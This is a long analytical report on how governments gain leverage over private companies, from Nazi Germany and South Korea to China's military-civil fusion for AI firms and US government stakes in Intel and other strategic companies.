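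Hayes, in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, replies that the regime rarely needed force because it had already made examples of people. It forced the sale of the aircraft maker Junkers in 1933 and made unwilling firms pay for a synthetic-fuel company in 1934. In 1937 Hermann Göring took over the steelmakers' iron-ore fields after hinting that he would charge their leaders with economic sabotage. Hayes also cites a private memorandum of October 1938 by a leading industrialist, probably the chairman of Germany's largest steel company, who wrote that mining had never been in such danger of expropriation. Buchheim and Scherner stress that the state seldom carried out its threats in later years. Hayes responds that the threats still mattered, just as nuclear weapons did during the Cold War although nobody had used one since Nagasaki.

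Hayes's most useful evidence concerns projects that companies wanted and the state did not. In early 1939 the chemical company Degussa asked for permits and materials to build a plant for metallic sodium, one of its traditional products, and another for hydrogen peroxide. The official in charge, a former employee of its competitor IG Farben, withheld them until 1942. Degussa believed that it had lost the lead in sodium to IG Farben as a result. It had the money and the legal right to invest, but the state rationed building materials and could therefore prevent it from building. The official first refused before the war began, so the war cannot be the whole explanation.

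Companies also feared that rivals would gain by cooperating more with the regime. When IG Farben hesitated to expand its synthetic-fibre output as fast as the regime wanted, officials helped to set up five new competitors. Hayes believes that this fear, along with expected profits, led IG Farben to accept the state's choice of Auschwitz as the site of a synthetic-rubber plant. These motives do not excuse its managers, who used concentration-camp prisoners to build the plant. When states and companies merge in this way, owners may give up some freedom and still prosper, while people with no part in the arrangement lose their liberty and their lives.

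By 2022 the dispute had narrowed to what *Fascism and Capitalism* (Bauerkämper, 2022) describes as largely a question of emphasis, with recent scholars seeing a hybrid of private property and state direction. The paper also describes how owners lost their independence in a different way in Fascist Italy, where the Depression had bankrupted many companies. A state holding company founded in 1933 took over so many of them that by 1935 it controlled firms with 42% of the country's joint-stock capital. The mining company Montecatini escaped bankruptcy with state help, but lost its independence in exchange.

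### When one government body regulates another

A government that owns a power station also has to make it obey the law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) predicts that regulation will work less well on public bodies than on private firms. A private firm can usually pass the cost of cleaner equipment on to its customers, but the manager of a public utility has to persuade politicians to raise charges. Fines are also less of a threat, since the public pays them, and a regulator can hardly close a city's only waterworks. Public bodies also have political allies. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, Congress exempted the dam from the law.

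Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities under two American laws. Their air pollution data covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and their drinking water data covered 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for differences such as size, past violations and local poverty.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
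|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air-pollution rules in a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent breach of air-pollution rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air-pollution breach | 1% less likely | No |
| Fine after an air-pollution breach | 20% less likely | Yes |
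| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The percentages make some small differences look large. A public water utility had about 0.02 more health violations a year than a similar private one, or one extra violation every 50 years. It also had one extra testing or reporting failure every five or six years. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the difference in violations was no longer statistically significant. They think this is because the facilities were too varied to compare.

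Public facilities may also have harder jobs, such as serving places that private firms avoid. *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, by Earnhart and Jacobson, concludes that forces beyond managers' control affect violations at public sewage works, and that managers with motives other than profit may respond more strongly to enforcement. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky himself warned against simplistic conclusions.

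Most of the public water utilities belonged to local governments, while federal and state officials enforced the rules. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about a ministry that regulates a company it owns. Such a ministry would have an extra reason to be lenient, because a fine would reduce the value of its shares.

### Politicians on the payroll

Firms can also seek protection from competitors by hiring politicians. Italian local politicians can keep their ordinary jobs while in office, so a company can employ a councillor who helps decide on its permits. In *Connecting to Power*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2023) matched records of firms, workers and politicians from 1993 to 2014 with company accounts, patents and election results. They found that market leaders were much more likely than their competitors to have political connections but much less likely to innovate,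 a pattern they call a "leadership paradox".

Politically connected firms survived longer and grew faster in revenue and employment, but not in productivity. Successful firms might attract politicians, so Akcigit and colleagues also compared firms connected to politicians who had narrowly won elections with firms connected to politicians who had narrowly lost. They found the same result, which suggests that the connection itself helped firms grow without making them more productive.

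In the model that Akcigit and colleagues use to explain this, connections have a real benefit because they help a firm get round burdensome rules. They do harm later, because a large firm can afford more of this help than a newcomer can, which makes it harder for better competitors to replace it. In the data, industries with more connected firms had less turnover and renewal, but that comparison can't show which caused which. The evidence is also about local politicians in a country with slow bureaucracy, and patents miss many kinds of innovation.

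### Close ties that paid

South Korea grew rich with much closer ties between government and business than these. After General Park Chung-hee seized power in 1961, his government arrested leading businessmen for profiteering and released them on the understanding that they would build the industries it wanted. It also nationalised the commercial banks, so it could cut off credit to a firm that disappointed it. Exports rose from about $100 million in 1964 to $10 billion in 1977. In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, the economist Nathan Lane found that the industries Park targeted in his heavy-industry drive of 1973 to 1979 expanded more than others and kept their advantage after the drive ended. Firms that bought their products benefited too.

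In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), the economist Alice Amsden argued that Korean subsidies worked because the government demanded results in return, especially exports. A shipbuilder might mislead a minister about the quality of its ships, but foreign shipowners would not buy bad ones. The government also usually supported several firms in an industry, so it could shift support among them. An Italian firm that gets a permit faster through its councillor faces no comparable test.

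Taiwan's government kept much of heavy industry in state hands, while smaller private firms did a large share of the exporting. Its protected car industry did not face the discipline of competing for foreign customers. For decades, the carmaker Yulon sold mainly to Taiwanese customers behind high tariffs, and it never became a major exporter. The contrast with Taiwan's electronics firms, which sold abroad, suggests that having foreign customers mattered more than how close firms were to the government.

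This discipline did not protect critics. In December 1974 the Korean newspaper *Dong-A Ilbo* lost most of its advertisers within weeks, after the intelligence service pressured them. Thousands of readers bought small advertisements to keep it going, but in March 1975 the management dismissed more than 100 journalists who had campaigned for press freedom. Taiwan remained under martial law until 1987. Both countries later became democracies with strong private firms, but the losses lasted for decades.

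The discipline also weakened as Korean firms grew. Hanbo, a steelmaker, collapsed in January 1997 with debts of about $6 billion, and a court convicted its founder of bribing politicians to obtain bank loans. The government had once been able to refuse any company, but it had allowed Hanbo to borrow far more than it could repay.

### Owning a company and being able to refuse

Legal ownership is a poor guide to who can refuse the government, as the comparison of Renault with HII suggested. An owner's independence depends on whether the government also controls the credit, supplies or permits the business needs, and on whether a court will intervene in time.

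Yang Chung-mo owned Kukje, one of South Korea's largest conglomerates, but depended on banks that followed the government's instructions. Yang had reportedly given less than other businessmen to funds favoured by President Chun Doo-hwan. In February 1985 the banks withdrew their support, and the government had the group broken up and its companies sold to competitors. Officials blamed Kukje's debts, which were heavy. In 1993, after the return of democracy, the Constitutional Court ruled that the government had acted unconstitutionally, but Yang never got the group back.

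## How has China tied AI companies to the party and the military?

Most of China's leading AI companies have private owners, who choose products, compete hard and sometimes become very rich. But their position is much like that of Yang Chung-mo, who lost Kukje when the banks turned against him, because they depend on a government that controls permits, the courts and much of the credit. The Chinese Communist Party also seeks their technology for the armed forces through a policy called military-civil fusion.

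### From motorcycles to drones

In 1978 China had big arms factories and a poor civilian economy, so Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. An ordnance works in Chongqing became one of the country's largest motorcycle makers. By the 2000s civilian firms were ahead in much of electronics and software, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wanted their technology. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015. He wants the PLA to draw on civilian technology and money, and civilian competition to push the inefficient state arms makers to improve.

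In January 2017 the party leadership created a central commission for military-civil fusion, with Xi as chairman, to make ministries and generals work together. The Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs, commands the armed forces and oversees weapons buying. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regulates civilian technology companies and houses the agency that licenses arms production. The ministry also oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that do military research.

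The Chinese military can attract private AI companies with incentives, without ordering them to help. A company that wants to sell speech-recognition software to the PLA needs a secrecy clearance and several other certificates. It can then look for tenders on a procurement website that the military opened in 2015. Its first contract will probably be small, but McFaul and colleagues report that suppliers that do well can get access to invitation-only contracts, which may pay better than civilian sales, and that registered suppliers also receive subsidies and prestige.

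Joint laboratories involve civilian researchers in military work before there is a product to buy. In January 2018 the search company Baidu opened one for military command technology with an institute of China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state arms maker. Universities do similar work under contract. According to a newspaper story carried by Magzter, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution, agreed to help the military track fast-moving targets and generate designs for underwater drones.

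Shared technical standards make civilian products easier for the military to use. A law in force since 2018 promotes adopting suitable civilian standards in the military and converting suitable military ones to civilian use. State investment funds, some set up specifically for military-civil fusion, finance companies' growth.

### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They defined "AI-related" broadly, to include drones, simulators and logistics systems as well as language and vision models. They used language models to extract details from the notices and checked a sample by hand. At least 3,789 organisations bid, and 1,560 won at least one contract. They looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more.

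| Type of supplier | Number | Contract value, where published | Share of that value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,000 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,000 |

Companies that reported no state ownership, which the study calls "nontraditional vendors", made up 72% of these suppliers. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but only about a quarter of the money. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92 contracts, and CETC won 90. Of the top 15 winners, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The only nontraditional vendor to win 20 contracts was iFlytek Digital, which sells speech processing and decision-support software.

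Suppliers classed as "nontraditional" can still have ties to the state. The study relied on what companies said about themselves, and it says that many probably have indirect or hidden state ties. iFlytek Digital used to belong to iFlytek, an AI company that helped build surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in 2021 to a group whose ultimate owners included iFlytek executives. Another supplier, Sichuan Tengden, has a founder who used to design fighter aircraft for a state company, and it took large investments from two provincial governments. It sold the PLA a combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying a complete weapon system.

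The notices that gave a price totaled only $535.5 million over two years, about what the US Navy pays the shipbuilder HII in three weeks. About a quarter of the notices gave no price, and classified purchases do not appear, so the true total must be much larger. The study also has no data from before 2023, so it is hard to tell whether private firms' share has grown. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, when China's technology industry was already expanding quickly, and McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion was responsible.

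The contracts are also weak evidence of compulsion, because thousands of organisations chose to bid, as American firms do for Pentagon work. The consequences a company would face for refusing matter more for the separation of economic and political power, and they depend on its other ties.

### Levers inside and around the company

The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate it. The party reported that 73% of private firms had one at the end of 2017, but its count covered only about 2.6 million of China's roughly 27 million registered private companies, so it must have left out most of the small ones. In a state-owned company, the party committee considers major decisions before the board does. It has no such formal right in a private company, where it recruits managers, runs study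 sessions and gives officials a way to hear about trouble early. Its influence there probably varies a lot, and when a senior executive is also the party secretary, outsiders can't easily tell whether the party is directing the company or the company is directing the party committee.

Officials have a more precise tool for companies that carry news and video, the golden share, which gives the state special rights through a small stake. The US government has also used golden shares. In April 2021 a firm owned by state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A 1% stake normally brings almost no influence, but this one, a "special management share", came with the right to appoint one of three directors. The state chose an official with a background in online propaganda. Weibo, a social network, had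 accepted a similar arrangement a year earlier, and a media unit of Alibaba did so in 2023. ByteDance said that it needed the arrangement for its Chinese news and video licences and that it did not affect business abroad. That may well be true, but it means that giving the state a board seat had become a condition of getting a licence.

The Chinese state can gain influence over AI companies by investing in them through guidance funds. A ministry or city puts in part of the capital, raises the rest from state companies, banks and private investors, and directs the fund towards industries that the government favours. In January 2025 state investors set up one for AI with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). Such a fund can be an ordinary minority shareholder, but it gains influence over a company when other investors withdraw, which foreign governments can cause. In December 2021 the US Treasury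 barred Americans from investing in SenseTime, a facial-recognition company, just before it was due to sell shares in Hong Kong. SenseTime completed the sale within weeks, with state-backed Chinese funds among the leading buyers.

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Another article requires intelligence agencies to respect people's lawful rights. Huawei, whose telecoms equipment many governments distrust, has argued that the law does not oblige it to spy abroad. The wording allows that reading, but the law also lets an agency decide later what help it wants, whereas a tax law specifies what a company owes. A Chinese company has no independent court in which to dispute the agency's request. The refusal test used so far sets aside demands that general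 law settles, but this law is too open-ended to really settle what an agency can demand, so the test still applies to requests made under it.

The government has also named an AI "national team". In 2017 the science ministry gave Baidu the lead in self-driving cars, Alibaba in city management, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlytek in speech. SenseTime joined in 2018, and by 2019 the team had 15 members. Each is supposed to open its tools to smaller firms in its field. The title seems to have brought more prestige than money, and it mostly went to companies that were already ahead. It is the weakest of these means of control, though a company that has accepted the title would find it awkward to refuse the ministry's later requests.

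### Jack Ma and Ant Group

Great wealth did not protect Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, when he criticized China's financial regulators. He controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company that planned to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise more than $34 billion, which would have been a world record. On 24 October, Ma told a conference in Shanghai, attended by senior officials, that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and that regulators were stifling innovation. Four regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. Ma was then not seen in public for almost three months.

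The regulators had a respectable case. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but funded only about 2% of its lending itself, so the banks that supplied the rest would have carried most of the losses. Draft rules published on the day of the summons required online lenders to fund at least 30% of the loans they made jointly with banks. A regulator in London or Washington might have wanted a similar rule. The timing is harder to defend, because Ant's lending model was already known and the securities regulator had cleared the listing less than two weeks before. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi had personally decided to stop the listing.

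In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market position, and Alibaba accepted the penalty. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6%. That July the authorities fined Ant roughly $1 billion, and Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, down from more than $300 billion before the halted listing.

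Ma spent long periods abroad, then returned to China in 2023. In February 2025 he sat in the front row when Xi met leading entrepreneurs. The founders of the AI company DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree also attended.

Ma remained a multibillionaire and did not go to prison, unlike Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who was imprisoned for ten years. But Ma had done far less than Khodorkovsky, who had paid for opposition parties, so his penalty was very heavy for a mild offence. Ma's case also shows that having many customers, as Renault does, is not always enough to make a firm independent. Ant had around a billion users, but they could not give it the financial licence it needed to serve them or the regulator's consent it needed to sell shares.

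### "AI-tocracy"

So far the government has mostly taken something from the companies, but *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether both sides also gain. It proposes that a government facing protests buys facial recognition, which helps it prevent more protests, and that the company uses the money and data from the contract to make better products, which then help the government.

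To test this, Beraja and three fellow economists combined several sets of records. From a database built from news reports, they took 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020, covering protests, public demands and threats. They searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 by police and other public-security bodies. In one of these purchases, from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The economists also counted each company's software products, using the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's register, where new software must be listed.

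Chinese officials bought more public-security AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (about 18 more episodes in a quarter), public-security AI contracts rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter, which is less than one extra contract. Purchases hardly rose before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

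A booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of protests. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a local protest happens, but it gives a police department no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition. A statistical procedure picked the most useful predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. Unrest predicted by the weather was also followed by more purchases, and the estimated effect was nearly twice as large as the estimate made without weather data.

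The study used the same method to test whether the technology reduces unrest. It compared how much unrest rose in favourable weather across places with different amounts of AI already installed. A simple comparison of unrest levels would mislead, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. In an average prefecture, a one-standard-deviation increase in favourable weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less. Where they had also bought many cameras, the reduction was about half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security made no clear difference, which suggests that the explanation is not simply that modern, well-run cities have fewer protests. In some versions of the main calculation, though, the result is only borderline statistically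 significant.

The companies also gained. Beraja and colleagues tracked them before and after their first public-security contract from a place with above-average recent unrest. Within two years, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five were for commercial customers, such as a recognition system for shops. Before the contract, these companies' output had not been growing faster than that of other companies. They also did better afterward than companies that won other kinds of government contract in equally restless places, so political connections are unlikely to explain all of the gain. The evidence from that comparison is weaker after adjusting for the size of the company and the contract.

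Police work probably helps AI companies because it supplies data and money that they can also use for commercial products. Video of millions of faces can train one product for the police and another for a shopping centre, and the contract money pays for engineers who work on both. Companies that won contracts became three or four percentage points more likely to start exporting, a large change because hardly any of these companies exported. The study found no sign that rivals without contracts produced less.

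This is good evidence that the government and the companies both gain, which puts the companies in a different position from Ma's. A facial-recognition company that helps to suppress protest has little reason to want a way out. The government also has a reason to leave the company's owners alone, because they might stop inventing if they were frightened. Montesquieu hoped that movable wealth would restrain a greedy king for the benefit of his subjects as well. Here the restraint protects the owners but not the protesters their technology helps to suppress.

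But the study did not measure what would happen to a company that declined a police contract, so it does not show that companies that benefit from working with the police are unable to stop. Having more commercial products should, if anything, make a company less dependent on the police. The study also states that it does not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or its AI industry mainly on repression. Its results cover facial recognition in the 2010s. Chatbots and coding tools learn mostly from text and code, so police video would be much less useful to the companies that build them.

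### Reluctant firms and overstated claims

Military-civil fusion works less smoothly than its name suggests. State arms makers remain shielded from competition for major weapons, and McFaul and colleagues found that new suppliers still face high barriers. Beijing has also used the term less in public in recent years, though its aims seem unchanged.

Some companies would rather not be associated with the military. DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, says that it makes no military products, and in April 2022 it suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine to keep its drones out of the fighting. In January 2024 Baidu's shares fell by more than 10% after a newspaper reported that a PLA university had tested a military system on Baidu's chatbot. Baidu said it had no connection with the researchers. Its 2018 laboratory with CETC is a reason not to accept every such denial, but the fall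 in its share price shows why a company with foreign investors might want to avoid military work, or at least keep it out of public view.

*Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), by Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, argued that the policy was still more an ambition than an achievement. It disputed the assumption, which American officials have sometimes made in writing, that any technology that reaches a Chinese company reaches the PLA. The Pentagon's evidence has at times been thin. When it called the phone maker Xiaomi a military company in January 2021, it relied partly on a state award to Xiaomi's founder for services to Chinese socialism. A judge blocked the decision within two months, and the government dropped it. Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the contract study, told an interviewer that there was momentum in Washington towards "the sledgehammer approach because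 it's easy", according to CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*.

Overstating AI companies' ties to the party and the military can also help create those ties. A company that loses American investors and customers has to find others, and the Chinese state is usually willing to take their place, as it was with SenseTime.

### Alibaba, DeepSeek and Manus in 2026

In June 2026 the Pentagon expanded its list of Chinese military companies from about 130 names to 188. The additions included Alibaba, Baidu, Unitree and the electric-car maker BYD. A listed company can still do business in the United States, but it cannot win Pentagon contracts, and from 2027 the Pentagon may not buy its products through other suppliers. *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon listed Alibaba, Baidu and BYD on the grounds that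 they were "affiliated" with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Unitree on the grounds that it had accepted a government designation as an innovative smaller firm.

A link to the ministry and the "Little Giant" label are poor tests of military ties. The ministry oversees arms production, but ordinary software companies also register their products with it. "Little Giant" is the official label for promising smaller firms, and it covers both Sichuan Tengden, which makes combat drones, and Unitree, whose robots danced on an American talent show. Alibaba may do military work that the Pentagon did not disclose, but the published reasons do not establish that it does.

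Alibaba sued the Pentagon over its listing. It had already dismissed dozens of Washington lobbyists, because American law stopped the Pentagon from dealing with contractors that shared lobbyists with a listed company. *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that a federal judge suspended that rule for Alibaba's lobbyists in October, though Alibaba stays on the list while its main case continues. In August an appeals court had told a lower court to reconsider DJI's listing, and another court had blocked the listing of the biotech company WuXi AppTec. Alibaba was thus able to challenge the American military in an American court and win part of its case, though it had not tried to challenge its own government in this way in 2021.

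DeepSeek was not among the additions that Tang named, although a senior US official had alleged in June 2025 that it was helping China's military and intelligence services. The Chinese arms industry does use its models. In February 2025, the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that ran on one. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so Norinco could use them without its permission, as could an American arms maker. Military use of an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence that its developer is close to the army.

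The AI company Manus tried to leave China. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, started there in 2022 and in March 2025 launched an agent that browses the web and writes reports. After raising $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, the company closed its Chinese offices, dismissed staff there and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it that December for more than $2 billion. China's National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, then ordered Meta to undo the purchase, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

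*Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus announced that it would become independent again. It had moved its headquarters, its legal home and much of its work out of China, which is more than the owner of a mine or a data centre could do. But the sale also needed a buyer willing to defy Beijing, and Meta had a lot of revenue to lose. Although its social networks are blocked in China, advertisers based there brought it about $18 billion in 2024.

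## What does a government get when it owns shares in a technology company?

When the Chinese state bought 1% of ByteDance's main subsidiary, it got one of three board seats. In August 2025 the US government took almost 10% of Intel, the only company based in the United States that can make advanced chips, and got no board seat. The shares alone gave the US government much less control over Intel than the Chinese state got over ByteDance's subsidiary. But the US government had other ways to pressure Intel, which it used to get the shares.

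### Two weeks in August

Intel lost about $19 billion in 2024. It was the largest beneficiary of the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that provided more than $52 billion to revive American chipmaking. In late 2024 the Biden administration agreed to pay Intel up to $7.8 billion as its new factories reached construction milestones. It had already awarded Intel a separate sum of up to $3 billion for the Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

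President Trump called the law horrible, and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signalled in early 2025 that he might withhold the grants. On 5 August Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, wrote to Intel's chairman about the many Chinese investments of its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Two days later Trump posted that Tan must resign immediately. Tan went to the White House on 11 August. Intel's board met three times in the next eleven days. On 22 August the company announced that the government would become a shareholder, and Tan remained chief executive.

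*Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026) gives the fullest account of these events. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the board and the Commerce Department over what he calls extortion. The complaint presents one side's case, but Trump's own remarks support much of it. Trump told reporters that he had suggested the country should get 10% of Intel, and that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

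Documents from the lawsuit that became public in November 2026 support this. According to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), they show that Commerce did not treat the deal as a negotiation. *Lawsuit reveals Trump’s alleged strong-arming of Intel* (Morales, 2026) attributes the threat of consequences to the president himself. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December.

Trump boasted that he had paid nothing for the shares. Paisner also argues that Intel got nothing meaningful in return, because the government already owed it the money. Both probably exaggerate. By June 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion of the factory grant and was owed another $850 million, but the rest depended on future milestones, and Tan had just announced that he would slow construction in Ohio. The deal paid the money early and released Intel from most of the conditions. It also cancelled clauses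 that could have made Intel repay the first $2.2 billion or share unexpected profits. These changes were worth something to a company that might have missed its targets, but it is hard to say whether they were worth a tenth of the company.

### Passive shares and active warrants

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the company's official notice to investors, gives the terms. The government promised $8.87 billion, with $5.7 billion for factories and the rest for the Secure Enclave. In return it would get up to 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at an average of $20.47 each, below the market price. About 159 million shares stay with a third party until Intel receives the Secure Enclave money. If some of that money never arrives, for whatever reason, the government still gets half of the shares tied to it.

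In its press release, Intel (2025) called the government's investment passive, with no board seat and no right to inside information. The Commerce Department must vote with Intel's board on almost everything, including the choice of directors. Paisner objects that this protects the board from Intel's other shareholders, and that Intel could have issued non-voting shares instead.

The government can vote as it likes in three situations. Two concern breaches of the agreement or threats to Intel's ability to fulfil it. The third covers any proposal that would end or seriously harm Intel's relationship with the US government. For example, if shareholders proposed that Intel stop making chips for the military, the government could probably vote all its shares against the proposal.

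The agreement also gives the government warrants, which let it buy another 240.5 million shares at a fixed price of $20 each, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business within five years. A foundry makes chips that other companies have designed, and the government wants an American one.

In August 2026 Intel offered new shares to investors at $95, according to Boardroom Alpha, which summarises company filings. If Intel sold the foundry when its shares were at that price, the warrants would give the government a profit of $75 a share, or $18 billion in total, at the expense of the other shareholders. This penalty increases as Intel's share price rises. So even if the government's shares are passive, its warrants give it a strong influence over whether Intel sells the foundry, which is the decision it cares about most.

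### A growing portfolio

The US government has taken stakes in companies before, usually to rescue them. In 2009 it took about 60% of the bankrupt carmaker General Motors, and it had sold all its shares by the end of 2013. The newer deals are mostly with companies that were not about to fail, and officials have bargained for several kinds of reward.

| Company | What the government got | What it gave |
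|---|---|---|
| US Steel, June 2025 | A golden share, with vetoes but no profits | Permission for Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company |
| MP Materials, July 2025 | About 15% of the company | $400 million, and a guaranteed minimum price for its rare earths |
| Nvidia and AMD, August 2025 | 15% of revenue from certain chips sold to China | Export licences |
| Trilogy Metals, October 2025 | An agreement to take 10% | Money, and approval of a road to its Alaskan mining claims |
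| Westinghouse, October 2025 | 20% of profits above $17.5 billion | Help with finance and permits for new nuclear reactors |

Much of this information comes from *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, and from Rami and Griffin's *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (2026). The Westinghouse terms are from the Washington Examiner's *Unusual government interventions into the private sector under Trump*.

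The golden share in US Steel has already changed a business decision. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the plant's 800 workers. Lutnick warned that the government would use its veto, and US Steel dropped the plan. The golden share gave the government more say over the plant than most large investors would have, although it had bought no ordinary shares.

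Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips, gave the US government revenue instead of shares. The government had restricted their sales to China on security grounds, then allowed some of them in exchange for a payment. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a more powerful chip if the government got 25% of the revenue. Such payments give the government a financial reason to judge the security risk acceptable, though they do not make the chips less useful to the Chinese military. The arrangement may be unlawful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a company that needs future export licences has little reason to object.

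More recently the government has moved into quantum computing, which uses quantum physics to work on problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. *The US Government Is Now a Shareholder* (moeonmargin, 2026), from a financial blog, counts nine quantum deals announced on 21 May 2026. By July the government had put about $26.7 billion into 30 deals, a third of it into Intel, according to *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026). An earlier count in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* attributes 16 of 29 deals to the Commerce Department and seven to the Pentagon. The Pentagon also has a new unit to arrange deals worth up to $200 billion, according to *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (Taylor-Kale, 2026).

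### Influence without votes

A company with a passive government shareholder still needs the government for other things. Intel wants military orders, export licences and tariffs that favour American factories, and it benefits when the president promotes it to customers. In June 2026 Trump announced that Apple would work with Intel on chips, and Intel's shares rose to a record. An analyst told Rami and Griffin that investors now see the government as both "a customer and a spokesperson" for the companies it owns. Whatever the agreement says about votes, Intel's managers have good reason to keep the president happy, because he could stop helping the company win customers like Apple.

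The government would have most of these levers without owning any shares. Morales reports that the president also intervened in Jensen Huang's reinstatement as chief executive of Nvidia, although the government's financial tie to Nvidia is a cut of revenue rather than shares. But owning shares gives officials a reason to use their powers on a company's behalf. The Commerce Department owns the Intel stake and decides which chips American companies may export. If it refuses Intel a licence, its investment may lose value.

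CSIS describes this as a potential conflict and cites no case in which it changed a decision. The record of publicly owned American power plants and waterworks is only indirect evidence that ownership will make Commerce more lenient, because the regulators mostly did not own what they inspected. Trilogy's deal is a clearer warning, because the government bought shares and, as part of the same deal, approved a road that would make them more valuable.

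Competitors and customers also have to take the stake into account. A company choosing between Intel and a foreign chipmaker knows that the president wants Intel to succeed, and it may need a favour from him. It might therefore give Intel an order it would otherwise have placed elsewhere. The order would look like commercial success in Intel's accounts, but it could leave Intel with less reason to improve. Similarly, Italian firms that employed local politicians grew faster than others without becoming more productive.

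The agreement gives the government no special access to Intel's information, though the government will learn a lot as the buyer of secret chips. Taylor-Kale, who ran industrial policy at the Pentagon under Biden, complains that the administration has published few details of how it structured its deals with companies. Without those details, the public can't tell what a company promised the government besides shares.

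The shareholding also makes it harder for the government to refuse Intel help. Officials can let an ordinary company fail, but the collapse of one in which the state has invested billions becomes a political scandal. Republicans attacked the Obama administration for years over Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt after receiving a federal loan guarantee of about $535 million. The government's stake in Intel is many times larger, so Intel's managers could expect officials to be sympathetic if they asked for more help.

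Intel has taken on new risks. It made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and it told investors that foreign governments might now treat it as a subsidised company. Bloomberg Government's *Intel's Deal With Trump Threatens Its Patent Defense Strategy* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the head of the US patent office refused to hear a patent challenge brought by a company partly owned by the Chinese state. Intel's opponents in patent disputes could try to use the same reasoning against it.

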